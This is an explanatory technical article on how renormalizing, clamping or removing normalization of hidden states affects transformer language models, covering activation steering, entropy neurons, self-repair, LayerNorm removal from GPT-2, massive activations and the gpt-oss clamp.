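# What renormalizing or clamping hidden-state magnitudes does to a language model's behavior and safety

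## What does it mean to renormalize or clamp a hidden state?

Renormalizing and clamping change a language model's hidden states while it runs. A model such as Llama or Qwen represents each piece of its input as a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, or vector, with a length and a direction. Renormalizing sets the vector's length to a chosen value. Clamping stops the vector from extending past a chosen point along one direction. Neither changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and the researcher can switch either edit off. The effect on the model's behavior depends on how the rest of the network handles a vector of a different length.

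### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025, *The Transformer Cookbook*). The self-attention part gives each token a weighted sum of information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

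The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Write it as h, with d entries, where d runs to thousands in current models. Its norm is its length:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

The example from here on is a toy hidden state with two entries, h = (3, 4), which has norm 5. Two dimensions are enough to show everything that matters about these edits.

Layers do not overwrite hidden states. Each part of each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so the hidden state is a running sum. Researchers call that sum the residual stream, a name for which later work cites Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, slightly simplified, one step of the sum is

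new h = h + F(Norm(h))

where F stands for the layer's computation. The layer adds its update to h itself, but it computes that update from Norm(h), a version of h with the scale taken out. Most of what follows comes from that mismatch.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Norm in the formula above is a normalization layer, and it comes in two common versions. The older one, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation:

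LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here μ is the mean of the d entries and σ² is their variance. The gain g and the shift b are vectors that the model learns in training. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a constant, around 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d) = ‖h‖ / √d

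Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* because they suspected that LayerNorm works by removing the effect of scale and that centering contributes little. On tasks such as translation and image classification, RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it.

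The last expression for RMS(h) implies that, before the gain is applied, the output of RMSNorm always has length √d, whatever the length of the input. The output therefore lies on a sphere, which the gain stretches into an ellipsoid that stays fixed after training. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) makes this precise in a lemma.

Take h = (3, 4) and a gain of 1. The root mean square is 3.54, and RMSNorm returns (0.85, 1.13). Now double the hidden state to (6, 8). The root mean square doubles as well, to 7.07, and RMSNorm again returns (0.85, 1.13). Zhang and Sennrich give the general rule: multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, and the two cancel. LayerNorm has the same property, apart from the negligible ε. (The example uses RMSNorm because LayerNorm is degenerate in two dimensions: it turns every pair of unequal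 numbers into −1 and 1 in one order or the other.)

Where a model applies normalization also matters. The original 2017 transformer normalized the running sum after adding each layer's output, which is called post-norm. Training such models was unstable, and Yang and colleagues describe the alternative, pre-norm, as the current standard. A pre-norm model normalizes only the input to each layer and leaves the running sum alone, with one more normalization after the final layer. Some designs also normalize each layer's output before adding it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists this variant among the attempts to limit the growth of hidden states. In both pre-norm models and this variant, the running sum is not rescaled between layers, so an edit can change the hidden state's norm.

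### Finding a direction

Two of the edits below need a direction that stands for something: truthfulness, say, or refusal. The usual recipe is subtraction. A researcher runs the model on examples that show the property and on contrasting examples that do not, records the hidden states at one layer, and takes the difference between the two means:

s = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

where m₊ is the mean hidden state on the first set and m₋ the mean on the second. Dividing by the length makes s a unit vector, a pure direction.

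An early form of the idea, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference between the hidden states of two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. With only one pair, that difference also includes much that is unrelated to the concept. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over many pairs, hundreds for some behaviors, and built each pair to differ as little as possible. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behavior and the other with the letter that matches its opposite. The researchers took the hidden states at the answer letter, so the question's topic and wording largely cancel in the subtraction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language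 Models* (2026) describes the mean difference as widely used.

A direction found this way is an estimate. It captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of examples, including differences the researcher did not intend, so editing a hidden state along it changes those too.

Two easily confused numbers describe how a hidden state h relates to s, and the difference between them matters for clamping. The projection ⟨h, s⟩ is how far h extends along s. The concept score is the projection divided by the norm of h, which is the cosine of the angle between h and s. With s = (1, 0), the example h = (3, 4) has projection 3 and concept score 0.6, so it lies 53.1 degrees from s. Doubling h doubles the projection to 6 but leaves the concept score at 0.6.

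### Four edits on one vector

Steering means changing hidden states along such a direction while the model runs. Its plainest form, additive steering, adds the same multiple of s to every hidden state:

y = h + αs

With α = 3, the example becomes (6, 4). The concept score rises from 0.6 to 0.83, as intended, but the norm also rises, from 5 to 7.21. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) treat this as the method's basic problem, because a single number, α, controls both changes. The same α also turns shorter hidden states more than longer ones that point the same way. Adding 3s turns (3, 4) by 19.4 degrees toward s, but turns (6, 8), which is twice as long, by only 11.5 degrees. Practitioners therefore often set α in proportion to the typical norm at the layer, which helps on average but still affects long and short hidden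 states differently.

The first of the four edits rescales the whole vector:

y = βh

Rescaling a hidden state multiplies every entry by the same factor, so its direction doesn't change. Researchers mostly rescale after another edit to restore the original norm, and this is what "renormalizing" usually means. For example, if steering changes a vector of norm 5 to (6, 4), shrinking it back to norm 5 gives (4.16, 2.77). The concept score stays at 0.83.

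A second edit leaves the hidden state alone and changes the normalization layer that stands between it and the next computation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replace the measured standard deviation with a constant σ̄, its average over many tokens:

FakeLN(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / σ̄ + b

The rest of LayerNorm is linear, and neighboring weights can absorb it, so replacing the measured scale with a constant effectively removes the normalization. Models need some further training to keep working after this change. In the RMSNorm version of the example, with the constant frozen at 3.54, (3, 4) still comes out as (0.85, 1.13), but (6, 8) now comes out as (1.70, 2.26), so the layer's output now depends on the input's norm.

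Rotating at fixed norm, the third edit, turns the hidden state toward or away from s without changing its length. Let r be the norm of h, and let v be the unit vector along the part of h that lies at right angles to s. In the example r = 5 and v = (0, 1). To reach a target concept score γ, compute

y = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

With γ = 0.8, the rotated state is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which still has norm 5. Adding a vector and then rescaling also preserves the norm, and the result, (4.16, 2.77), is the same as rotating to a score of 0.83. But rotating to a fixed target gives every token the same concept score, while adding a fixed vector and rescaling gives each token a score that depends on its original hidden state.

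The fourth edit clamps one projection. A threshold τ marks how far the hidden state may extend along s, and the edit removes only the excess:

y = h − max(⟨h, s⟩ − τ, 0) s

With τ = 2, the projection of 3 exceeds the limit by 1, so the edit subtracts one s and gives (2, 4). A hidden state whose projection is 2 or less is unchanged. Replacing max with min turns the limit into a floor, and a floor of 5 would change the example to (5, 4). Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use the floor version in *The Assistant Axis* and call the method activation capping.

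| Edit | Result | Norm | Projection on s | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Double the vector | (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Add 3s | (6, 4) | 7.21 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Add 3s, then rescale to norm 5 | (4.16, 2.77) | 5 | 4.16 | 0.83 |
| Rotate to a concept score of 0.8 | (4, 3) | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Clamp the projection to at most 2 | (2, 4) | 4.47 | 2 | 0.45 |

The last row shows that clamping does not preserve the norm, so an edit along one direction also changes the next layer's input along the other. The clamp left the second entry at 4, but the normalization step before that layer now divides by a smaller number, so the entry arrives as 1.26 instead of 1.13. In a model with thousands of dimensions, this effect is small only if s accounts for a small part of the norm.

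Unlike rotation, clamping also depends on the hidden state's norm. The hidden states (1.5, 2), (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so all three have a concept score of 0.6. A ceiling of 2 on the projection leaves the first unchanged but lowers the second's score to 0.45 and the third's to 0.24. If the concept depends only on angle, the clamp changes some states more than others even though they express the concept equally. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without measuring which projections are normal for that model at that layer. Lu and colleagues set theirs from such measurements.

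### What rescaling changes

Rescaling a hidden state in a pre-norm model might seem to have no effect, because every layer normalizes its input, which cancels the scale. McClendon and colleagues say that what a layer computes depends on the direction of the hidden state "far more than on its scale".

The update, however, goes back into the sum, and the sum has not been normalized. Suppose the next layer, on reading h = (3, 4), writes the update u = (0, 5). Double the hidden state to 2h = (6, 8). The layer reads the same normalized input as before and writes the same u. The two sums are

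h + u = (3, 9), at 71.6 degrees from s

2h + u = (6, 13), at 65.2 degrees from s

Both hidden states started at 53.1 degrees. The update turned the short one by 18.4 degrees and the long one by 12.1 degrees, so they now point in different directions. The next layer will normalize its input again, but no normalization can undo this difference in direction.

The general case takes one line of algebra. For any positive factor c,

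ch + u = c(h + u/c)

and since the factor in front does not affect the direction, ch + u points the same way as h + u/c. Multiplying a hidden state by c has the same effect on direction as dividing the next layer's update by c. Stretching makes the existing content count for more against what the layer adds, and shrinking makes it count for less. With a very large c the later layers can hardly move the hidden state at all. With a c near zero they write almost on a blank page.

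The effect is harder to calculate beyond the first layer after the edit. The second layer receives a state with a different direction, so it computes a different update, and the discrepancy carries through the later layers. Attention also spreads it to other tokens, but only from the second layer on, because the first layer uses the normalized version of the rescaled state, which is unchanged. The change in the final output therefore has to be measured in each model. From the algebra alone, we can tell that an earlier edit changes the relative weight of more updates, and that rescaling the hidden state after the last layer has no effect because the final normalization cancels it.

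Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, treat the same fact as a defect in model design. Norms tend to grow with depth, since even an update at right angles to the hidden state makes the sum longer. In their experiments, norms in standard models reached up to 120 times those in their modified models. A late layer must then produce a very large update to have any effect. Because normalization discards each token's norm, the layer cannot match the size of its update to that token and can only get the size right on average.

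The first remedy they consider multiplies every update u by the current scale of the hidden state h. Doubling h would then double u, so their sum would keep its direction and rescaling would be harmless. That version was highly unstable in training, so their final design also removes the part of each update parallel to the hidden state. Ordinary pre-norm models don't scale their updates to match the hidden state.

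Removing normalization can have a similar effect in a different way. A feed-forward part built from the simplest common components, with no constant terms, doubles its output when its input doubles. Yang and colleagues point out that normalization would make no difference to a network in which every layer behaved this way and the output ignored scale. Real layers contain constant terms and attention, so their output doesn't grow in proportion to their input. The comparison still shows why the norm affects how much a layer's update counts: the layer computes the update from a normalized input, which no longer carries the norm.

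The same arithmetic shows that restoring the norm after steering weakens the push toward s once the next layer adds its update. Adding 3s gives (6, 4), and shrinking that back to norm 5 gives (4.16, 2.77). The two vectors point the same way, so the next layer computes the same update for both, again taken to be (0, 5). The first becomes (6, 9), at 56.3 degrees from s, and the second becomes (4.16, 7.77), at 61.8 degrees. Without steering, the angle would have been 71.6 degrees. Steering therefore leaves the longer vector about 15 degrees closer to s and the renormalized one about 10 degrees closer.

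Restoring the norm lets later layers change the steered state more than they can after plain addition. This could help if those layers correct a distorted state so that the model produces sensible text, but it could also weaken the steering, or do both. Additive and norm-preserving steering that start at the same angle therefore do not have equal strength in later layers. If the norm-preserving version does less damage, an experimenter still has to show that this isn't just because it steers the model more weakly.

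### Why people make these edits

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, freeze or remove normalization so they can separate the contributions of the model's components. LayerNorm divides the hidden state by a scale that depends on the whole state, so each component's contribution to the output depends on what all the others added to that state. Replacing the scale with a constant makes the output a simple sum of the contributions. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models for this reason, not to improve their behavior.

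Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multiples of a steering vector made free-form answers worse, as judged by GPT-4 and human readers, so they limited the range of multipliers. One possible cause is that the hidden state becomes far longer than any the model encountered in training. Norm-preserving steering instead rotates the hidden state and keeps its length fixed. It assumes that a hidden state's direction encodes concepts and that preserving its length keeps the text coherent. Aparin and Gaintseva point out that work on these methods had done little to examine either assumption.

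Clamping changes a hidden state only when it leaves a permitted range, whereas additive steering pushes every hidden state, even when the model is already behaving well. Lu and colleagues use a clamp to keep a chat model near its usual assistant persona when a conversation pulls it toward other characters.

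## What happens when normalization is removed or extreme values are clipped?

In a running model, the last normalization layer limits how confident the model can be. It normalizes the final hidden state before a matrix called the unembedding turns that state into a score for every possible next token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Multiplying every score by the same positive number keeps the ranking but changes the confidence. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Halving the scores to 2, 1 and 0 gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

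The final normalization layer fixes the length of the vector passed to the unembedding, apart from the learned gain, which limits how large the logits can get however long the hidden state grows. If that layer is removed, the logits can grow without limit as the hidden state grows.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Some models use this last step to regulate the confidence of their predictions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how. A neuron here is one entry of the intermediate vector inside a feed-forward part. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons add unusually long vectors that barely change any token's score relative to the others. This is odd because training penalizes large weights, so a large weight that does nothing should shrink.

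These neurons change the model's confidence by changing the norm of the hidden state. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, and about a dozen directions of the hidden state have almost no effect on those scores. The neurons write almost entirely into those directions. In the toy example, we can add a third entry that has no effect on the scores, so that h = (3, 4, 0), with norm 5. A neuron that adds 5 to the third entry produces (3, 4, 5), with norm 7.07. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the first two entries to 71% of their former size. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same but the confidence falls. Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and later work also calls them confidence neurons.

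To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average (mean ablation) and measured the change in the model's loss, once letting the final LayerNorm's scale change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found the same kind of neuron in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In repetitive text, where a model tends to continue the pattern with great confidence, these neurons raise the entropy of its predictions, which increases the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it a lot when the model is wrong.

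Rescaling a hidden state can interfere with this mechanism. If the toy state is doubled to (6, 8, 0) before the neuron writes its 5, the norm rises only from 10 to 11.18, so the scores shrink to 89% of their size instead of 71%. If the neuron's activity stays the same, scaling up the state therefore makes the model more confident without favoring any token.

### How rescaling hides the removal of a component

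The measured scale also changes when an experimenter removes something from the model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of one attention head, one of the units that work side by side in each self-attention layer, with its output on unrelated text. The score of the correct next token often fell by less than the head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to that score, because something later in the model compensated. Researchers call this self-repair.

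Part of the compensation involves no other component at all. Let S be the final normalization's scale before the removal and S′ the scale after it. Then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of those 10 points, and S/S′ is 1.02 because removing the head shortens the hidden state slightly. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 because normalization scales up the remaining contributions by 2%.

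Replacing a head's output usually shortens the hidden state, probably because heads tend to write in directions that the rest of the model also favors. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Swapping in output from unrelated text shortened the state on 90.66% of those tokens, and replacing the output with zeros shortened it every time. For another head in that model, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping. Averaged over many layers, the change of scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. They suggest either not replacing outputs with zeros or freezing the normalization scale during the experiment.

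*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) did freeze it, in a test on a well-mapped GPT-2 Small task. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the model's preference for the correct name. Removing them reduced that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

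The method ranks every other head by how much more its removal matters once the three main heads are gone. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. When Gong and colleagues held every normalization scale at its value from the unedited run, that figure rose to 98.3%. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. This suggests that in this circuit, backup heads mostly compensate for the missing heads, and rescaling mainly makes the backups harder to distinguish from other heads.

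The same caution applies to clamping, because a clamp can also shorten a hidden state, and normalization then amplifies whatever the clamp did not change. If removing a direction barely changes the answers, the direction may still be important. Repeating the run with the normalization scale frozen separates the effect of removing the content from the effect of amplifying the rest.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

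Running a model with a permanently frozen scale is much harder than freezing the scale for one measurement, even though the scale looks nearly constant. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the standard deviation of GPT-2's hidden states varies little from one prompt to another, except at the first token and at the marker that separates documents. Even so, replacing every measured scale with a constant at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond recovery. The loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, either became NaN (not a number) or stayed far above 20. Guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

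The failure is consistent with how the residual stream adds up each layer's update. Without normalization, a token whose scale is twice the average enters each layer at twice the expected size. The layer then adds a wrong update to the running sum, so the next layer receives an input that is further off.

Baroni and colleagues therefore removed the LayerNorms one at a time, training the model for two to six steps between removals so it could adapt. Each step covered about half a million tokens. They began with ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then replaced the LayerNorms before the feed-forward parts with constant versions, starting with the first. Next they did the same for the inputs that determine which tokens attention draws on, then for the inputs that determine what it copies, and last for the final LayerNorm.

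An extra penalty during training pushed all tokens toward the same scale. An early version without it worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models. Even with the penalty, the method needed a lot of tuning for the two largest sizes. Some runs still failed when gradients exploded, most often while the researchers removed the normalization before attention's copying step.

The table gives the resulting losses. The control was fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place. The Pile is a broader collection that includes code and legal documents, and its filtered version omits sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

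| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (300 steps) | Original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| | Control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| | No LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium (500 steps) | Original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| | Control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| | No LayerNorm | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large (600 steps) | Original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
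| | Control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| | No LayerNorm | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| XL (800 steps) | Original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| | Control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| | No LayerNorm | 2.505 | **130.220** | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals on OpenWebText only because they had extra training on that kind of text. They score 0.01 to 0.07 worse than the control, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling once training is over.

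On the Pile, the gap to the control widens with size, from 0.03 for Small to 0.08 for Medium and 0.13 for Large, and performance collapses at XL. On the filtered version, the gaps for the same four sizes are 0.06, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02. Most of the extra damage in the larger models therefore seems to come from text containing tokens that the models did not see while adapting to the removal of LayerNorm.

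### Three sequences out of ten thousand

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a mean loss of 130.2 on The Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians are similar, at 1.09 for the edited model and 1.01 for the original, and the ranges that hold 99.9% of the values end at 48.6 and 43.0. Baroni and colleagues traced the whole difference in means to three of the 10,000 test sequences. The excess loss averages more than 400,000 per token over the roughly 3,000 tokens in those sequences, and the largest individual losses reach about 5 million.

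Ordinary text triggered the problem. One sequence begins in a court opinion, one in a Go program and one in the license text of a C++ file. In each, the problem first appeared just after a line break, when the next token was a tab, a page-break character or another line break. Those combinations did not occur in the fine-tuning data. In the Go program, the loss reached 51 at the first tab, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10²². It then mostly returned to normal for more than a hundred tokens. At an ordinary pair of brackets, it jumped from 11 to about 600,000, and it stayed above 6,000 for every later token that Baroni and colleagues list.

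A loss of 600,000 requires some wrong token to have a score about 600,000 higher than the right one. The original GPT-2 XL cannot produce such a gap, because its final LayerNorm limits the scores. Without normalization, a hidden state that grows too large reaches the next layer, and finally the unembedding, at its full size. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, which would explain why the error persisted, though Baroni and colleagues did not test this.

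Only a test that looks for the worst cases would have caught the failure of GPT-2 XL. The model would have passed a check of its average loss on ordinary web text or its median loss on The Pile. A multiple-choice benchmark might not have revealed the problem either. Heimersheim tested the earlier GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the likeliest ending for a passage. That model scored 29.5%, against 30.0% for a fine-tuned control. Guessing among the four endings would score 25%, so neither model had much ability to lose. Loss was a more sensitive measure than HellaSwag. Heimersheim estimates that a rise of 0.05 in loss is comparable to training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

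### Overconfidence without LayerNorm

Milder overconfidence also appeared beyond those three sequences. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered the average entropy of the predictions from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034.

The confidence neurons account for part of this. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. Ablating them in the original cut entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The same ablation changed neither in the model without LayerNorm. The neurons still wrote long vectors into directions that the unembedding ignores, but the model no longer computed a scale from the hidden state that those vectors could change.

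Confidence neurons are not the whole explanation. Ablating the three strongest ones in the GPT-2 Small control lowered its entropy to match that of the version without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained. Removing LayerNorm also had a much smaller effect on typical text in GPT-2 XL. Calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, and the model without LayerNorm was slightly less confident than the control. This largest model looks nearly well calibrated on filtered text but fails catastrophically on a few unusual inputs.

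Removing LayerNorm helped interpretability, but less broadly than researchers had hoped. A common method estimates each attention head's direct effect by treating the final LayerNorm scale as a constant. Its average error was 49% of the size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm. Another method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one run's hidden states with another's. Removing LayerNorm did not improve it, although many people had blamed LayerNorm for its errors.

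### Newer ways to do without normalization

The collapse of GPT-2 XL was avoidable. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually fade out all the chosen normalization layers together. Each layer outputs a weighted mix of the normalized state and a copy of the state multiplied by fixed numbers. The weight on the normalized part falls smoothly from 1 to 0. They treat the last normalization layer separately from those inside the model, having found that it has a different function.

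With the final normalization in place, lengthening the last hidden state cannot lower the loss, because the layer cancels the change. Without it, lengthening the state raises the correct token's probability whenever that token already has the highest score. If p is the token's probability and m is its score minus the runner-up's, lengthening the state by a small fraction lowers the loss by at least (1 − p)m times that fraction. With scores of 4, 2 and 0 and the first token correct, lengthening the state by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.003. The gain is tiny but always available, so the scores keep growing. Kanavalau and colleagues call this logit chasing and saw it in their training runs.

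To prevent the collapse, Kanavalau and colleagues add a penalty that holds the final hidden states near one fixed scale. Baroni and colleagues' penalty only pulls tokens toward the average of the current batch, which can drift. With the new procedure, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile with every LayerNorm removed and 2.53 with only the final one kept. For GPT-2 Large, keeping the final LayerNorm gave a higher loss, 2.79 compared with 2.65 without it. Since the new procedure differs from the earlier one in several ways, it is unclear which change prevented the collapse. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to extreme activations and unfamiliar text as an open question.

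They also trained small models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, gradually removing normalization during training. Loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5% when they kept the final normalization layer and by 0.8% to 1.8% when they removed it too. Removing the inner normalization layers let a 30-million-parameter model generate text up to 1.18 times as fast.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed normalization because a model's computations are easier to check formally without the division it requires. The model was the size of GPT-2 but used a version of attention that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. All 25 normalization layers were removed during fine-tuning on about 1.3 billion tokens, and loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087.

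Other designs clip instead of rescaling. Dynamic Tanh replaces the normalization layer with tanh(αx), where α is a learned number. The function is applied to each entry x separately, which squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Unlike rescaling, clipping entries separately can change the vector's direction. For example, capping each entry at 3.5 turns (3, 4) into (3, 3.5), which changes the vector's angle from 53.1 to 49.4 degrees.

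Whether clipping extreme values helps depends on how much data the model is trained on. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch with either LayerNorm or Dynamic Tanh, which clips extreme values. With 64 million parameters and only 1 million training tokens, Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss on new text by 27.3%, because the model with LayerNorm had memorized its training set. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 18.8%. At 3.78 billion parameters and 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 27.9%, though that result was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

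Measurements of the 64-million-parameter model support this explanation. When the model was trained on little data, 49% of the values lay in the flat part of the curve, compared with 23% when it was trained on more. A plain hard clip produced the same pattern. In models built like Llama, two of six runs with Dynamic Tanh failed to learn at all. Verma traced the failures to SwiGLU, a feed-forward design that multiplies two computed vectors entry by entry, which can produce very large values. All these runs used far less data per parameter than normal training does, and Verma notes that earlier work found Dynamic Tanh about as good as normalization at large scale.

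Removing normalization from the GPT-2 models required new weights, so a user can't simply switch it off, and the modified models differ from the originals in more than the missing layers. GPT-2 dates from 2019, its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and it continues text but was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Baroni and colleagues measured loss, confidence and the accuracy of interpretability methods, but not refusal. If normalization were removed from a chat model, it might refuse fewer harmful requests, refuse as many as before or become erratic, and the GPT-2 results don't show which to expect.

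### Very large activations on the first token

The tokens that needed special handling in GPT-2 have counterparts in many models. A few entries in the hidden states of one or two tokens, usually including the first, grow to hundreds or thousands of times the normal size. Researchers call these entries massive activations. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600 early in the model, and by then it is close to ten times the norm of other tokens.

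Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that these extreme values appear abruptly, at one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's values are ordinary until layer 7. There, the learned gain of an RMSNorm favors the entries where that token's values are already large, and the feed-forward network amplifies the result enormously. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single entry in the feed-forward network's input triggers the extreme values in six models from four families. Once that entry passes a certain level, the network's output approaches a quadratic function of its input, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the output.

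After that layer, the norm and direction of the first token's hidden state stay nearly the same through the middle of the model and from one text to another. Later layers add their updates to a running sum, and ordinary updates can barely turn a vector hundreds of times their length. The attention part of every later layer therefore receives almost the same normalized vector at that position, whatever the text is about.

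A constant vector is useful to attention. In the standard design, a head's weights over the tokens must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

Weakening the attention sink slightly did not reduce accuracy in one experiment. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked a tenth of the entries in the input to attention, the ones that the normalization layer's gain amplifies most, and did not change the residual stream. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 80.3% to 80.7% on PIQA, which asks which of two ways to do an everyday task makes sense. The researchers recommend moderately reducing the dominance of attention sinks instead of eliminating them.

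There is also evidence that the large values themselves are useful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they arise only because the residual stream serves too many functions at once. It gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel that held only the answer. During training, the first-token outlier formed again inside that channel, and a penalty meant to keep most of the channel's entries near zero made the outlier stronger.

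The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm complicate this account. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout, yet the model predicted text almost as well as it had with LayerNorm. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Attention sinks can therefore survive without a very large norm if the model can adapt through retraining. This fits the idea that extreme values solve a problem created by normalization. When every layer divides by the scale, a very long vector is a good way to keep one token constant. A model that learned this solution may still depend on it if an edit removes the extreme values without retraining.

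Edits to the norm have to account for the first token's unusually large hidden state. Capping every hidden state in GPT-2 Medium at a norm of 500 would barely change most tokens' vectors but would shrink the first token's about sevenfold. Each later update would then be about seven times as large relative to that vector, which is normally constant but could start to drift. Clipping its few huge entries would change its direction immediately. Rotating hidden states at a fixed norm avoids the shrinking, but it can still turn the first token's vector away from its usual direction unless the experimenter excludes that token.

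### The clamp inside gpt-oss

At least one widely used family of models has a built-in clamp, though not on the residual stream. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with freely downloadable weights. Both apply RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward part. Each feed-forward part consists of smaller networks called experts, which use a version of SwiGLU that a footnote describes as unconventional, "including clamping and a residual connection".

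The footnote does not give the limit or the reason for it. The findings on massive activations and on Dynamic Tanh suggest a reason, since multiplying two vectors entry by entry can easily produce very large values. A clamp there bounds the values inside an expert before the expert adds its update to the running sum. It does not cap the sum itself, which dozens of layers still add to.

The gpt-oss models also change attention so that a head need not attend to anything. If a head gives token i the raw score aᵢ, its attention weight is

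wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(aⱼ))

where b is a number that each head learns. With two tokens at a score of 0 and b = 2, each token gets a weight of about 0.11, and the remaining 0.79 goes to no token. That should remove the need for an attention sink.

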